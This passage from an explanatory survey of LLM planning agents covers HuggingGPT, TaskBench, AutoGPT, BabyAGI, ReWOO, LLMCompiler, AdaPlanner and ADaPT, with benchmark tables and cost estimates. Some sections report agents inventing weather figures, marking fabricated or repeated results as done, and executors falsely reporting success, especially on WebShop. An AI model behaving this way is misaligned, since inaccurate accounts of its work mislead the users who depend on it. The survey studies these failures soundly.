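The scores are low, even for GPT-4, given that these requests needed only two tasks on average. Every model also did better on graphs, which ought to be harder, so the columns may be swapped. GPT-4's 58.33% is 14 out of 24 and GPT-3.5's 18.18% is 4 out of 22, and each total matches the number of requests given for the other column. But GPT-4's 41.36% isn't a whole number of requests out of either total, so a swap doesn't explain the whole table. With so few requests, the ranking of the models is more informative than the exact percentages.

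The automatic tests also scored only the type of each task, not its arguments. In the example of the girl and the boy, a plan could send the boy's photo to the captioning model instead of the new picture. The user would then hear a description of the wrong image, but the plan would still get full marks.

The examples in the prompt made a considerable difference. To measure it, the researchers used the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P*, the share of predicted tasks that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of required tasks that the model found:

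F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

When the examples covered ten types of task instead of two, GPT-3.5's F1 score on graph requests rose from 43.4% to 64.2%, and GPT-4's from 54.0% to 66.9%. Adding more than about four examples helped little. So part of the models' apparent planning ability is familiarity with the format and the available task types.

### From a good plan to a satisfied request

A second test followed requests through the whole system. The researchers chose three to five task types at a time and wrote requests that needed them, 130 in all. Three experts then judged whether each plan could run, whether it made sense for the request, and whether the final result gave the user what they had asked for. They judged GPT-3.5's choice of models in the same way:

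| Experts' judgment | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b | Alpaca-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan can run | 91.2% | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Plan makes sense | 78.5% | 58.4% | 32.2% |
| Model choice can run | 93.9% | – | – |
| Model choice makes sense | 84.3% | – | – |
| Request succeeded | 63.1% | 15.6% | 6.9% |

With GPT-3.5, over 90% of plans and model choices could run, but only 63% of requests succeeded. At first sight, most of the failures seem to come from execution and the reply. Between 85.1% and 91.2% of requests had both a plan and a choice of models that could run, depending on how often bad plans and bad model choices fell on the same requests. By this measure, 22 to 28 percentage points were lost in the later stages.

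Under the stricter judgments, which count only plans and model choices that made sense, the same calculation gives a range of 62.8% to 78.5%. That leaves between zero and about 15 percentage points of failures for the later stages to explain, assuming that a request can't succeed with a senseless plan or model. The gap is therefore weak evidence that execution was the main problem, since many plans could run without suiting the request. Figures for each request would settle the matter, but the paper gives only averages.

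More than half of Vicuna's plans made sense, but fewer than one request in six succeeded, so most of its sensible plans still ended in failed requests. Vicuna also had to choose the executors and write the reply, and it may have done both badly.

Shen and colleagues named four limitations themselves:

- The plan is only as good as the language model, and may be impossible to carry out or needlessly roundabout.
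- Repeated calls to the language model make the system slow.
- The context window restricts how many model descriptions the prompt can hold. They were writing when some models had only just reached 32,000 tokens.
- The language model sometimes ignores the required format or gives a wrong answer, which can interrupt the program.

HuggingGPT makes braces slightly more likely in the model's output to reduce the chance that the plan is invalid JSON. If the plan is still invalid, the released program drops it and answers like an ordinary chatbot.

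### TaskBench

A set of 46 requests is too small to show where plans go wrong. In November 2023, largely the same group released a much bigger test with 17,331 samples. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, created it by working backwards from the answers. Their starting point was a *tool graph*, a map of which tools can follow which. They drew up three of these:

| Set | Tools | Links | When two tools are linked |
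|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 | 225 | One tool's output is the right type of input for the other |
| Multimedia | 40 | 449 | Same rule |
| Daily life services | 40 | 1,560 | Always, because any service may follow any other |

A program picks a small piece of the map with up to ten tools. The piece can be a single tool, a chain, or a graph with branches. GPT-4 then writes a request that needs exactly these tools in this arrangement, and fills in their parameters. The researchers call this method *back-instruct*. Because the right tools and links are known before the request exists, nobody has to work out a reference plan afterwards.

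Requests written this way can be strange, however. In one rejected sample, the user wants to know the sentiment of a text that seems to be a comment on a training video, expand the text, find the video's address and change the video's speed. Automatic checks and human reviewers removed about 40% of the samples. When three experts rated 50 samples from 1 to 5, the requests averaged 3.89 for naturalness, compared with 2.18 for requests that GPT-4 wrote after choosing the tools itself. The match between request and reference plan averaged only 3.66, so some of the reference plans are probably still wrong.

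TaskBench scores the choice of tools, the links between them, and the parameters, which HuggingGPT's automatic tests had left out. GPT-4 did best overall. Its F1 scores were:

| Set | Tools | Links | Parameter names | Parameter names and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 81.5% | 54.7% | 77.3% | 60.9% |
| Multimedia | 90.9% | 69.3% | 87.1% | 72.3% |
| Daily life services | 96.9% | 80.5% | 97.0% | 71.1% |

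Shen and colleagues conclude that it is harder to understand how tools relate than to pick the right ones. That may be true, but part of the difference in scores arises because one wrong tool makes every link to it wrong, even if the model has not misunderstood how the tools relate. Suppose the correct plan is a chain of four tools, A to B to C to D, and the model replaces B with a wrong tool. Three of its four tools are right, for an F1 score of 75%, but only one of its three links is right, for a score of 33%.

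Long plans are rarely right in every detail. The researchers counted how often GPT-4 reproduced the entire graph. The last column below shows how often it would have to get each tool right, links included, to reach that result if every mistake were independent of the others (the *n*th root of the third column, for *n* tools):

| Tools in the plan | Requests | Whole graph right | Equivalent rate per tool |
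|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,059 | 96.2% | 96% |
| 2 | 278 | 84.5% | 92% |
| 3 | 1,313 | 60.4% | 85% |
| 5 | 731 | 41.6% | 84% |
| 8 | 60 | 25.0% | 84% |
| 10 | 64 | 31.3% | 89% |

The rate per tool hardly changes for plans with three or more tools. Longer plans seem to fail mainly because they contain more decisions that can go wrong, not because each decision gets harder. Some of the plans counted as wrong may also be valid, since an exact match accepts only one plan.

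In a sample of 50 predictions per model, GPT-4 never left out a required tool, but it made two mistakes with dependencies and three with parameters. GPT-3.5 left out a tool twice and made eight mistakes with dependencies and 11 with parameters. One request was to download a recording from a web address, reduce the noise, add reverb and join the recording to another file. GPT-3.5 skipped the download and passed the web address to the noise filter. Its plan looks reasonable, much like GPT-3's household plans, but the filter needs an audio file.

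### What a plan-only test misses

TaskBench doesn't run the plans it evaluates. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *m&m's* that it has no working tools and that its requests mention files, such as "example.png", that don't exist. They built a smaller benchmark with 33 working tools and used 882 requests, each needing one to three tools, to compare writing a complete plan in advance, as HuggingGPT does, with planning one step at a time and getting feedback after each step.

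All ten language models chose tools better when they wrote the complete plan first, although the difference was smaller for the stronger models. This was because models that planned step by step tended to stop once they received a message that a step had succeeded, even if part of the request was unfinished. A plan written in advance still lists the remaining tasks. However, the comparison favours complete plans in one respect, because Ma and colleagues included only fixed sequences of tools. None of the requests required the model to choose its next step based on an earlier result, which is where HuggingGPT's design is weakest.

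They also found that feedback from checks or running the tools made many more plans executable, particularly for weaker models, but didn't reliably improve the choice of tools. An error message can show that a parameter has the wrong name, but it usually can't show that the user wanted something else.

TaskBench has become easier for newer models. *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (2024) described GPT-4-turbo as already strong on it, and suggested that the tool graphs were small and that the model's training data might have covered the same platforms. In *ToolLIFT*, You, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on the Hugging Face and multimedia sets. On held-out Hugging Face requests, it scored 98.7% for tools and 87.9% for links, though these scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's from 2023 because the data was filtered. Only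 77.4% of its plans had every call and argument correct. Choosing the tools is now close to solved on this test, but passing the right information between them is still a problem.

Like HuggingGPT, ToolLIFT first writes a plan in terms of general functions, then picks a specific tool for each. When You et al. removed the first step, the share of fully correct plans on the Hugging Face requests fell by less than two points, to 75.6%. On the daily life services, which the model hadn't seen in training, it fell from 69.3% to 55.3%. In this experiment, the coarse plan helped more when the tools were unfamiliar.

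## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: plans rewritten inside a loop

BabyAGI and AutoGPT, two programs from the same spring as HuggingGPT, give the model the result of every step and let it rewrite its plan, whereas HuggingGPT's planner never receives the result of a task. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, shared the first version of what became BabyAGI on 28 March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT two days later. Both spread quickly. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes users posting videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads and using AutoGPT to prepare podcasts.

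### AutoGPT's prompt

An AutoGPT user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program inserts them into a long fixed prompt, which Lilian Weng reproduces in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023). The fixed part includes:

- constraints, such as working without help from the user and saving important information to files, because short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words;
- 20 commands, including searching Google, reading a website, writing a file, running Python code, sending a tweet and doing nothing;
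- advice to criticise its own behaviour constantly and to finish in as few steps as possible, because every command has a cost.

The model has to reply in JSON, the format HuggingGPT also used. The reply contains a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan as a short bulleted list, a criticism, a summary for the user, and one command with its inputs. The program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. AutoGPT's *Introduction* sums up the concept as "let an LLM decide what to do over and over". This is a ReAct loop in which the model fills in more fields at each step.

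The original AutoGPT had no separate planner. The model broke the goal down in a plan field, which it rewrote in every reply, and the program acted only on the command. If the plan listed a search and the command sent a tweet, the program would send the tweet. In the terms used here, it was a plan in context. People often describe AutoGPT instead as a program that breaks a goal into subtasks and then works through them, and IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* goes further and presents it as a framework that coordinates a team of agents.

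The team description does have some basis. Four of the 20 commands let the model start, message, list and delete other agents, though it might never use these commands. By default, the user also had to approve every action, an outside check that the prompt didn't mention.

### Three steps to a weather report

LangChain, an open-source library for linking calls to language models, has a version of AutoGPT that uses almost the same prompt as the original but only four commands: search, write a file, read a file and finish. LangChain's *AutoGPT* includes the log of a complete run from 18 April 2023, in which the goal was to write that day's weather report for San Francisco.

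| Call | Plan field | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the current weather; write the report | Search | 54°F and sunny, feels like 66°F |
| 2 | Write the report | Write a file | File saved |
| 3 | Use the finish command | Finish | The run ends |

After each step, the program stores the model's reply and the result in a memory outside the model. It turns the text into an embedding so it can later look up steps similar to the current one. The memory was empty before the first call. The second prompt contained the first step twice, once among the recent messages and once from the memory. By the third call, the program had dropped the earlier replies from the recent messages, so they reached the model only through the memory.

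The model did everything it had planned, but it made up part of the report. The file listed a forecast high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no chance of rain, but the search result contained no forecast. It mentioned the range 63° to 81° only to explain which temperatures count as pleasant. The plan was adequate for such a small job, but the model failed in carrying out the second step.

The criticism field didn't help. In the second reply, the model wrote that it needed to check the report was accurate, but the same reply included the command to save the invented figures. In the third, it wrote that it should make sure it had met all its objectives before finishing, but it ended the task in that same reply. It could have opened the file or searched for a forecast, but nothing required it to.

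Memory becomes more important on longer runs. Once a step has dropped out of the recent messages, it returns to the model's context only if the lookup happens to retrieve it or the model has saved the information to a file. The prompt suggests thinking about similar events to remember. This can work because the lookup is based on similarity, but the model must first detect that something may be missing.

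### BabyAGI's three calls

BabyAGI began as an attempt to automate a startup. Nakajima had seen people use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" and, as Kahn reports, wondered whether GPT-4 could run the entire company. He soon decided that the program worked better as an agent for general tasks, and cut it to 140 lines, of which 105 were code.

Unlike AutoGPT, BabyAGI keeps its tasks in a real list outside the model. The list starts with a single task, usually "Make a todo list". In every round, the program takes the first task off the list and calls the model three times. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* gives the prompts for its version:

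1. **Execute.** The model receives the objective, the current task and the names of up to five finished tasks, and writes a result.
2. **Create tasks.** It receives the objective, the task just finished, its result and the unfinished tasks. It then writes new tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones.
3. **Reprioritise.** It receives the objective and all unfinished tasks, including the new ones, and puts them in order. The prompt adds: "Do not remove any tasks."

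The program always runs the first task on the list, so the plan is partly enforced. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* contrasts AutoGPT, which plans each step individually, with BabyAGI, which plans a whole sequence and then acts on it. That is about right for BabyAGI's first round, but the model can add to the list and reorder it after every task.

The original BabyAGI also had no tools. Its execute call could only produce text, so LangChain's guide describes an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks".

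### How the list grows

The guide includes a run of three rounds with the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco:

| Round | Tasks on the list at the start | Task carried out | Result | Tasks ahead of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, ending with publication | – |
| 2 | 5 | Gather the expected temperature range | 55°F to 68°F | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | Check the current weather | 65°F and clear, with a range of 60°F to 70°F | 7 |

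The run then reached its limit of three rounds without producing a report. At the start of the second round, the agent had two tasks to complete before writing the report. One round later it had seven, including a comparison with San Francisco's historical average, which nobody had asked for.

The length of the list follows a simple rule. If it has *L* tasks at the start of a round and the model creates *c* new ones, then the next round starts with:

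*L′* = *L* − 1 + *c*

In this run, the model created five tasks in each of the first two rounds, so the list grew from 1 to 5 to 9. The list only gets shorter in a round where *c* is zero. But the second prompt is a request for new tasks after every result and doesn't include the option of adding none, while the third includes an instruction not to remove any. Adding tasks is sensible when a result is unexpected, but BabyAGI doesn't check whether a new task helps achieve the objective.

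All the temperatures in the table are invented, because this version had no access to weather data. They also contradict each other, apparently because the model didn't receive its earlier results. The program saves every result but retrieves only the names of finished tasks for the execute call. In the third round, the model's input showed that the temperature range had already been gathered, but not that it was 55°F to 68°F. Even with real data, the model would have had to write the report without any of the figures.

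### Ten rounds for a finished job

Search results don't solve the problem of knowing when to stop. In *BabyAGI*, a page of LangChain's JavaScript documentation, a ReAct loop with a search tool handles the execute call. The objective was a short weather report for San Francisco. In the first round, the agent was supposed to make a to-do list, but it instead reported sunny weather, 70°F, light winds and low humidity, which was more or less what the user wanted.

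The program has no step that compares results with the objective, so it carried on for nine more rounds. The next list had eight tasks, none of which was to write the report. The agent was now supposed to research the past week's humidity and draw graphs. Some of its later results were:

- **Round 4:** Asked for the past week's average rainfall, it returned a "forecast" of "7-hour rain and snow", which looks like the label of a weather map.
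- **Round 5:** It reported an average wind speed of 3.2 metres per second for the past month.
- **Round 8:** Asked for a graph, it returned a description of the graph, almost word for word as in the task. It had no tool for drawing one.
- **Round 10:** It researched the past month's average wind speed again, and this time reported 2.7 metres per second.

The program counted each of these tasks as finished. The prompts may explain why one was repeated. The create call has to avoid overlap only with unfinished tasks, and neither it nor the reprioritising call receives the names of finished ones. The execute call does, but by then the program has already chosen the repeated task.

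This list grew to 12 tasks in round 3, stayed there for two more rounds and fell to six by round 10. One reason it didn't keep growing was probably accidental. In rounds 3 to 5, the last task breaks off mid-sentence, as if the model's reply had reached its maximum length, and any later tasks would have been lost. So a shrinking list isn't proof of progress either.

### Tests on shopping and household tasks

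Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested AutoGPT with several language models. In WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon, the agent receives a request, such as one for a folding storage box in faux leather, 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, for less than $160. It can search, click on items and options, go back and buy. A purchase succeeds only if the product, its features, options and price all match the request. The researchers used only the first 50 requests, mainly because GPT-4 was expensive.

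Their other test was ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, with tasks such as cleaning a bar of soap and putting it on the countertop. The researchers used 134 games that the trained agents had not seen.

The comparison agents were built by *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy demonstrations of the task. The WebShop agent used one small language model to write the search query and another to choose products and options. The ALFWorld agent had learned from expert demonstrations of the games. AutoGPT received only the goal, a list of commands and one to three examples of using them.

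| Agent | WebShop: right purchase | WebShop: any purchase | ALFWorld: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 68% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 96% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 86% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation learning | 22.7% | 100% | 30.6% |
| Always buy the first search result | 6.0% | 100% | – |

Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use and could outperform agents trained for the task. On WebShop, however, AutoGPT with GPT-4 led the imitation-learning agent by less than one request in 50, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It bought nothing in about a third of cases, but its purchases were right more often, at 35% against 23% for the trained agent. It was also limited to 20 steps, while the trained agent had 100.

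The ALFWorld result is stronger. GPT-4 won 65 games and imitation learning 41, again with fewer steps allowed (35 against 50).

None of this shows that AutoGPT's plan field helped, because the researchers never ran the agent without it. The model mattered a great deal, since replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same design raised the number of games won from 10 to 65. Worked examples may have mattered too. Yao and colleagues' ReAct agent had won more ALFWorld games with a 2022 model, but its prompt included examples of whole games. Yang and colleagues suspected that the lack of such examples held back GPT-3.5 and Claude, which struggled with unstated steps such as how to heat a mug.

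The weaker models also stopped too early. GPT-3.5 completed 86.6% of the ALFWorld games but won only 7.5%, and Claude completed 79.1% and won 8.2%. "Completed" seems to mean that the agent declared the game finished before running out of steps, so in most of their failures the agent stopped with the task undone, much as in the weather run, rather than looping endlessly.

### Why the agents repeated themselves

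Users complained that AutoGPT got stuck in loops, and developers mostly attributed this to its memory. If the record of a step has dropped out of the prompt and the memory lookup doesn't return it, the model may well try the step again. This is surely part of the explanation, but a model can repeat a step even when the record is still in the prompt.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added the imitation-learning agent's suggestion to each prompt. In one example, GPT-3.5 was looking for a mug and a desk lamp. It had just gone to shelf 2, with the result "Nothing happens", and the agent suggested going to shelf 2. In its criticism, the model wrote that it should have examined the shelf more thoroughly the first time, and then it went to shelf 2 again. Without the suggestion, it had decided to try shelf 3. The prompt included the "Nothing happens" result, so missing memory did not cause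 the repeated move.

In ALFWorld, the suggestions reduced GPT-3.5's wins from ten to four. The imitation-learning agent was a poor source of advice because it often got stuck, repeating moves such as "go to shelf 5" until its steps ran out. GPT-4 disagreed with 85% of its suggestions and won 69 games with them, compared with 65 without. On WebShop, where the trained agent gave better advice, five suggestions per step raised GPT-4's success rate from 24% to 32%. Outside advice can help, but the model has to be able to distinguish good advice from bad.

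The same model writes AutoGPT's criticism field in the same reply as the plan, before the command has run, so the field adds no outside information. The model can use it to catch a command that makes no sense, but not to find out that a forecast is wrong. In three of the four GPT-4 replies that Yang and colleagues print, the model filled in the field with "N/A". Any invented fact that the model misses here goes into the history, where later steps may treat it as established.

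Errors could also come from the output format. Vicuna scored zero on WebShop because it couldn't format its replies as required, and Weng observed that much of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing the model's output. She also thought language models were bad at adjusting their plans after unexpected errors. If she is right, a model may still fail to recover from an error even when it is asked for a new plan at every step.

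### What a run cost

Because AutoGPT sends the whole prompt again at every step, most of the cost comes from rereading. GPT-4's cheapest version cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens in spring 2023. For a run of 50 steps with 8,000 input tokens each, close to the most that this version accepted, the input cost was:

50 × 8,000 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $12

Replies of 150 tokens each would add only 45 cents to the cost. An agent that succeeded in a quarter of such runs would cost about $50 per success.

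A repeated step costs as much as a useful one, in this case 24 cents for the input. If a user turned off approvals and the agent looped for eight hours at two steps a minute, the bill would be about $230. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these agents was accidentally running up large charges. Nakajima warned BabyAGI's users about the cost of running it continuously.

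### What became of the two projects

In September 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) announced a very different product under the same name. Users of the platform build an agent as a workflow of blocks, each of which performs an action, such as sending an email, calling a language model or checking a condition. A person now writes the plan, and the platform enforces it. Richards advertised "predictable execution", which the original AutoGPT could hardly offer.

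Since then, the company has returned to letting a model assign the work. AutoGPT now sells a team of AI "experts" for jobs such as research and sales. Users can instruct these experts directly or through a lead agent called Otto. Users who want precise control over a workflow can still use the visual builder. The original program still exists as AutoGPT Classic, but its developers no longer fix its bugs or update the software it depends on.

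Nakajima writes in *BabyAGI* that he has archived the 2023 version too. The current BabyAGI is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself, based on a database of functions that it can store and run. According to PyPI's *BabyAGI* page, Nakajima took this approach because earlier attempts to expand the program had convinced him that the best route to a general agent was "the simplest thing that can build itself".

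## Separate planners and executors, and how they repair a failing plan

From May 2023 on, researchers looked for designs between HuggingGPT's fixed plan and the constant plan rewriting in AutoGPT and BabyAGI. They separated the planner from the executor so that the planner would run only once, or only after a failure. This can save a lot of money, but the system then needs a way to detect failures.

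### A plan with blanks

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, cut the planner off from all tool results. (The name is short for "reasoning without observation".) Their planner writes the complete plan in one call. Each entry has a sentence of explanation, a tool with its input, and a label for the result that the tool will return. For the Lisbon trip, with €195 set aside for food and sights, the tool calls might be:

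```
#E1 = Google[cheapest return fare to Lisbon in May]
#E2 = Google[cheapest hotel room in Lisbon in May, per night]
#E3 = Calculator[#E1 + 2 × #E2 + 195]
```

A component called the *worker* runs these calls. When the fare arrives, the worker substitutes it for #E1 wherever that label appears, much as HuggingGPT did with its tags. The *solver*, a second call to the model, then reads the request, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer. If the fare is €310 and the room €90, the calculator returns €685, although the planner never saw either price. The plan can therefore handle an unexpected price, but not an empty search result, because the remaining steps stay the same whatever the search returns.

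With GPT-3.5, ReWOO was slightly more accurate than a ReAct loop with the same tools, and much cheaper:

| Test | ReAct | ReWOO | Best without tools | Tokens, ReAct | Tokens, ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.4% | 66.6% | 80.6% | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K | 62.0% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| Questions on a 2023 speech | 64.8% | 70.2% | 60.8% | 1,840 | 1,049 |

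The fourth column shows that the model did better on TriviaQA and GSM8K with no tools than with either design. Accuracy on HotpotQA also tended to fall as the researchers added tools. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but not with seven, and in 17 of them it had misused a tool, for instance by looking up a celebrity on Yelp.

ReWOO plans before seeing any results, yet it worked as well as ReAct, which plans with the results in view. To find out why, Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each method. They found bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs. In 18 ReAct runs the context window filled up, which never happened with ReWOO. After one unhelpful search result, ReAct often alternated between the same two tools. But ReWOO's plans more often relied on a search that returned nothing useful (29 runs against 20). A typical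 plan looked up a person's Wikipedia page and then tried to extract their age, which the page didn't give. ReWOO's solver also more often drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence (11 against 3).

The researchers also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. They call ReWOO relatively robust, and it was more robust than ReAct, but both systems scored well below the 37.8% that the same model achieved when asked the questions directly, without tools.

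ReWOO is poorly suited to environments the planner knows nothing about. In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to put a vase in a safe, and the vase could be on any of a dozen shelves or in any of several drawers and cabinets. A planner that can't see any results would have to plan a search of every one.

### What rereading costs

Most of the saving comes from reading the same text fewer times. Let *c* be the length of the fixed prompt, with its instructions, tool descriptions and examples. Let *s* be the number of tokens that each step adds, and *n* the number of steps. The first call in a ReAct loop reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *s*, the third *c* + 2*s*, and so on. The total is:

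*nc* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2

With a single plan, the planner reads *c* tokens and the solver reads *c* + *ns*, which makes:

2*c* + *ns*

For *c* = 2,000 and *s* = 500, this gives:

| Steps | ReAct loop | One plan and one final call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 6,500 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 42,500 | 9,000 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 135,000 | 14,000 | 9.6 |

The loop's total grows with the square of the number of steps, while the single plan's total grows linearly. This assumes that the tools don't use a language model themselves. On HotpotQA, the measured ratio was 4.9 with only about five steps, which is higher than expected from the table. One reason is that *c* was larger for ReAct, because its worked examples had to include tool results, some of them long Wikipedia passages, while ReWOO's contained only plans.

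*Prompt caching* lowers the cost of a ReAct loop. The provider stores its processed version of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text, as nearly every call in the loop does. Of the 42,500 tokens in the ten-step run, 6,500 are new and 36,000 repeat the previous prompt. If a repeated token cost a tenth of the normal price, the run would cost as much as 10,100 new tokens, not much more than the 9,000 for the single plan.

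That discount is only an example, but the 76% saving it would give is realistic. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Xu and colleagues charged every token at full price, so ReWOO's cost advantage would probably be much smaller today. But caching doesn't shorten the history the model has to work from, and each call in the loop still has to wait for the one before it.

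### Running the plan in parallel

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMCompiler, a system designed to reduce the time spent waiting. Compilers, which translate program code for a processor, look for instructions that can run at the same time. LLMCompiler does the same with tool calls. Like HuggingGPT, it works from a task graph and starts every task whose inputs are ready. But it doesn't wait for the complete plan, so the first search can begin while the planner is still writing later tasks.

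On questions that compare two people or things, LLMCompiler was 1.8 times as fast as a ReAct loop and cost about 30% as much. On a movie recommendation test with eight independent searches, it was 3.7 times as fast and cost 15% as much. It was about as accurate as ReAct on the first test (62.0% against 62.5%) and more accurate on the second (77.1% against 72.5%), even though ReAct used an improved prompt that discouraged repeated calls and early stopping.

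Some of the gain doesn't require a complete plan. OpenAI had just introduced parallel function calling, which lets a model request several independent calls in one reply. This alone was 1.6 and 2.8 times as fast as the loop on the two tests, but it still needs another model call whenever a task depends on an earlier result.

In WebShop, LLMCompiler opened all the products that a search returned (usually ten) and compared them before buying. With GPT-3.5, it made the right purchase for 48.2% of 500 requests, against 19.8% for ReAct, but took 10.5 seconds against 6.0. ReAct often bought something before it had seen enough, like the Lisbon traveller who buys the ticket before checking the hotels. LLMCompiler avoided this mistake partly because the researchers had given it a tool that opens every result.

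LLMCompiler can also replan by sending the results of completed tasks back to the planner, which then writes a new graph. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 2, 4, 4 and 7 can be combined as 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. In each round, the system proposes partial solutions, rates them and keeps the best. If none has reached 24, the planner writes a graph for another round. With GPT-4, the system solved 75.3% of the games in an average of 84 seconds. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that runs the same kind of search mostly one call at a time, solved 74% in an average of 241 seconds. The test shows that replanning can be fast, but it provides little evidence about recovery from unexpected problems, because the need for several rounds was known from the start.

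### Checks written into the plan

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) detects surprises by having the model write its plan as a Python function in which every subgoal ends with an *assertion*, a line of code that stops the program unless a stated condition holds. The planner therefore states in advance what should be true after each subgoal. HTN operators list their effects for much the same reason, but a person writes them.

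In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to put clean lettuce on the dining table:

1. The program runs the plan. The game describes a countertop in a sentence that mentions a knife, a lettuce and a soap bottle. The plan includes a small call to the model, which picks out the name of the lettuce so that later actions can use it.
2. The plan then tries to clean the lettuce away from a sink, which the game doesn't allow, so a check fails.
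3. The program sends the model an error report with the agent's location, what it is holding and its last three interactions with the game.
4. The model writes a new plan, in which the agent goes to a sink first, and chooses the step at which to resume. The agent continues from step 3 and doesn't have to start the game again.

With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner won 80.6% of the 134 games, compared with 47.8% for a ReAct loop and 53.0% for Reflexion, in which the model writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and then starts over.

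Results from a second test, MiniWoB++, are consistent with the idea that feedback made the difference. MiniWoB++ is a collection of small computer tasks, such as searching a website or forwarding an email. On the nine tasks where the page changes in response to the agent's actions, AdaPlanner succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for RCI, a method that corrects only the next action. On the 44 tasks without such feedback, the success rates were nearly equal, at 93.2% for AdaPlanner and 92.7% for RCI.

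However, replanning alone was not enough. When the researchers replaced the code with ordinary language, the ALFWorld score dropped from 81% to 46%, roughly the level of the ReAct loop. They think code leaves the model less room to invent things. In code, a failed assertion also stops the program. The checks still catch only the errors the planner anticipated, since an assertion that the agent is holding a mug will pass even if it is the wrong mug.

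### Splitting a subtask only after it fails

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, repaired plans by breaking a failed subtask into smaller ones. They argued that a planner often can't know in advance which subtask will be hard. A mug may be on the first countertop or in the last cabinet. ADaPT therefore lets a ReAct loop try the whole task first, and calls the planner only if the loop fails. It then treats every subtask in the same way:

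```
ADaPT(task, depth):
    if depth > maximum depth: return failure
    if executor(task) reports success: return success
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)
    results = ADaPT(subtask, depth + 1) for the subtasks
    return logic(results)
```

The first call has a depth of 1. The planner usually writes three to five subtasks and joins them with AND if all must succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough. Suppose the executor fails to put a clean mug on the desk. The planner might write "find and take a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk". If the executor then can't find a mug, the planner splits that subtask into "look on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer".

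The researchers compared this with other ways of using GPT-3.5. TextCraft is a text game they built from Minecraft recipes, in which many ingredients must first be made from other ingredients.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| One detailed plan in advance | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Repeated attempts at the whole task | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
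| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion and the repeated attempts, so its advantage didn't come just from trying more often. It also used more levels of planning when the task required them, where one level means that the executor managed alone. On recipes with two levels, ADaPT succeeded 78.2% of the time, against 26.9% for the ReAct loop, and its successful runs used 1.9 levels on average. On recipes with three levels, it succeeded 38.7% of the time, against 1.8% for ReAct, and used 2.8 levels. A good planner could also help a weaker executor. On a set of practice games in ALFWorld, the open model LLaMA-2 won 20.4% on its own and 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as its planner.

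The weak point is the executor's report of success, because a false report ends the search for a better solution. The reported success rate was only slightly above the true one on ALFWorld and TextCraft, but more than 30 percentage points above it on WebShop, where a product may only partly match a request.

ADaPT also never replaces a plan. If a subtask still fails at the maximum depth, the failure passes upwards, and any plan that joined that subtask to others with AND fails too. ADaPT doesn't undo the actions of a failed attempt either. For example, if an agent has paid for the wrong flight, splitting "book a flight" into smaller steps won't fix the mistake.

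Trying a task before splitting it can use more tokens. With the figures used above, the executor reads 42,500 tokens in a failed attempt of ten steps. The planner then reads 2,000, and the executor reads 15,000 for each of two five-step subtasks, for a total of 74,500. Splitting the task at the start would have taken only 32,000. The reason to decompose on demand is therefore accuracy. Plans written in advance did much worse in these tests, and on WebShop they did worse than no plan.

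### Letting the agent decide when to split

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReAcTree*, removed the need to fail first. Each subtask gets its own ReAct agent, which may act, write a thought or expand the task into smaller subtasks. ReAcTree adds a third set to ReAct's actions *A* and language *L*:

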